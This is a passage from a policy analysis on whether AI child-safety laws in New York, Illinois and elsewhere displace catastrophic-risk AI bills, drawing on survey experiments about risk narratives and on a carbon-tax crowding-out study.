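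New York enacted safeguards for AI companions in May 2025 as part of the state budget, which legislators have to pass. The safeguards require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. A month later, both chambers passed the RAISE Act, a catastrophic-risk bill, as separate legislation, so legislators were still interested in regulating AI after passing the companion rules.

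Illinois is the most direct comparison because its legislators had a choice of bills. Two bills combining child safety with catastrophic risk stalled in the spring of 2026, and SB 315 became law in July. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Legislators evidently did not need child-safety provisions to pass some of the strictest frontier duties in the country. It is harder to say whether those provisions hindered the combined bills, which may have stalled because their sponsors preferred another bill.

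There is no sign that child-safety bills crowded out catastrophic-risk bills in these three legislatures. But crowding out was less likely there, because all three have Democratic majorities that were already willing to regulate technology companies, and their sessions are long enough for several AI bills. It is more likely where sessions are short and support is weak, as in Utah, though White House opposition explains more of what happened there than a lack of time does.

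### What experiments say about crowding out

Two sets of experiments have tested parts of the displacement argument on individuals. Neither involved child-safety laws.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that AI safety groups' talk of human extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased algorithms. In three preregistered survey experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how worried they were about different risks.

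Participants were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence that worrying more about one AI danger does not make people worry less about another. It should reassure child-safety groups that joining a letter about extinction will not reduce public concern about chatbots.

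The result is weaker evidence on whether attention to present harms changes concern about catastrophic risks, which matters more here. The headlines about present harms were not about bereaved families, so this evidence doesn't show whether reading about Sewell Setzer's death would make a parent more receptive to an argument about bioweapons. The experiments also measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines. Committee time before a recess is limited, so child-safety bills could still displace catastrophic-risk bills, whatever the chairman worries about.

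Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* that a small policy can crowd out support for a larger one, the kind of effect AI safety groups might fear. The small policy was a "nudge" that would enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. The larger one was a carbon tax, which would cut emissions more but cost people money. Across six experiments, support for the tax fell when participants also considered the nudge. One experiment used people involved in making policy, so the effect was not limited to the general public.

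The researchers think the nudge reduces support for the tax because it offers false hope of solving the problem without much cost. The effect disappeared when participants learned how little the nudge would achieve and saw the tax as less costly. The nudge itself remained just as popular.

One weakness of the comparison with AI is that a green energy plan and a carbon tax both address climate change, while a crisis protocol for suicidal teenagers does nothing about stolen model weights, and few people would think it did. Child-safety bills would crowd out catastrophic-risk bills only if voters or legislators thought of "AI" as one problem that any AI law partly solves, as some probably do. The NBC exit poll combined AI with data centers in one question, and a candidate can campaign on having "taken on Big Tech" without saying which danger the law addressed.

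The experiments apply more directly to weak measures against catastrophic risk itself. A kill switch that only the company controls, or a voluntary accord with auditors, addresses the same danger as a power to block unsafe models but burdens the companies far less. The accord that six of them signed with President Trump on September 29 can't have caused the stalemate in the Senate, which Everett and Gold had reported early that morning, but senators who dislike binding rules can cite it when the talks resume. ARI had already tried to counter this argument in its letter two weeks earlier, where it called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward but explained that they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". That is close to what worked in the carbon experiments, where people kept supporting the tax once they knew how small the nudge's effect was.
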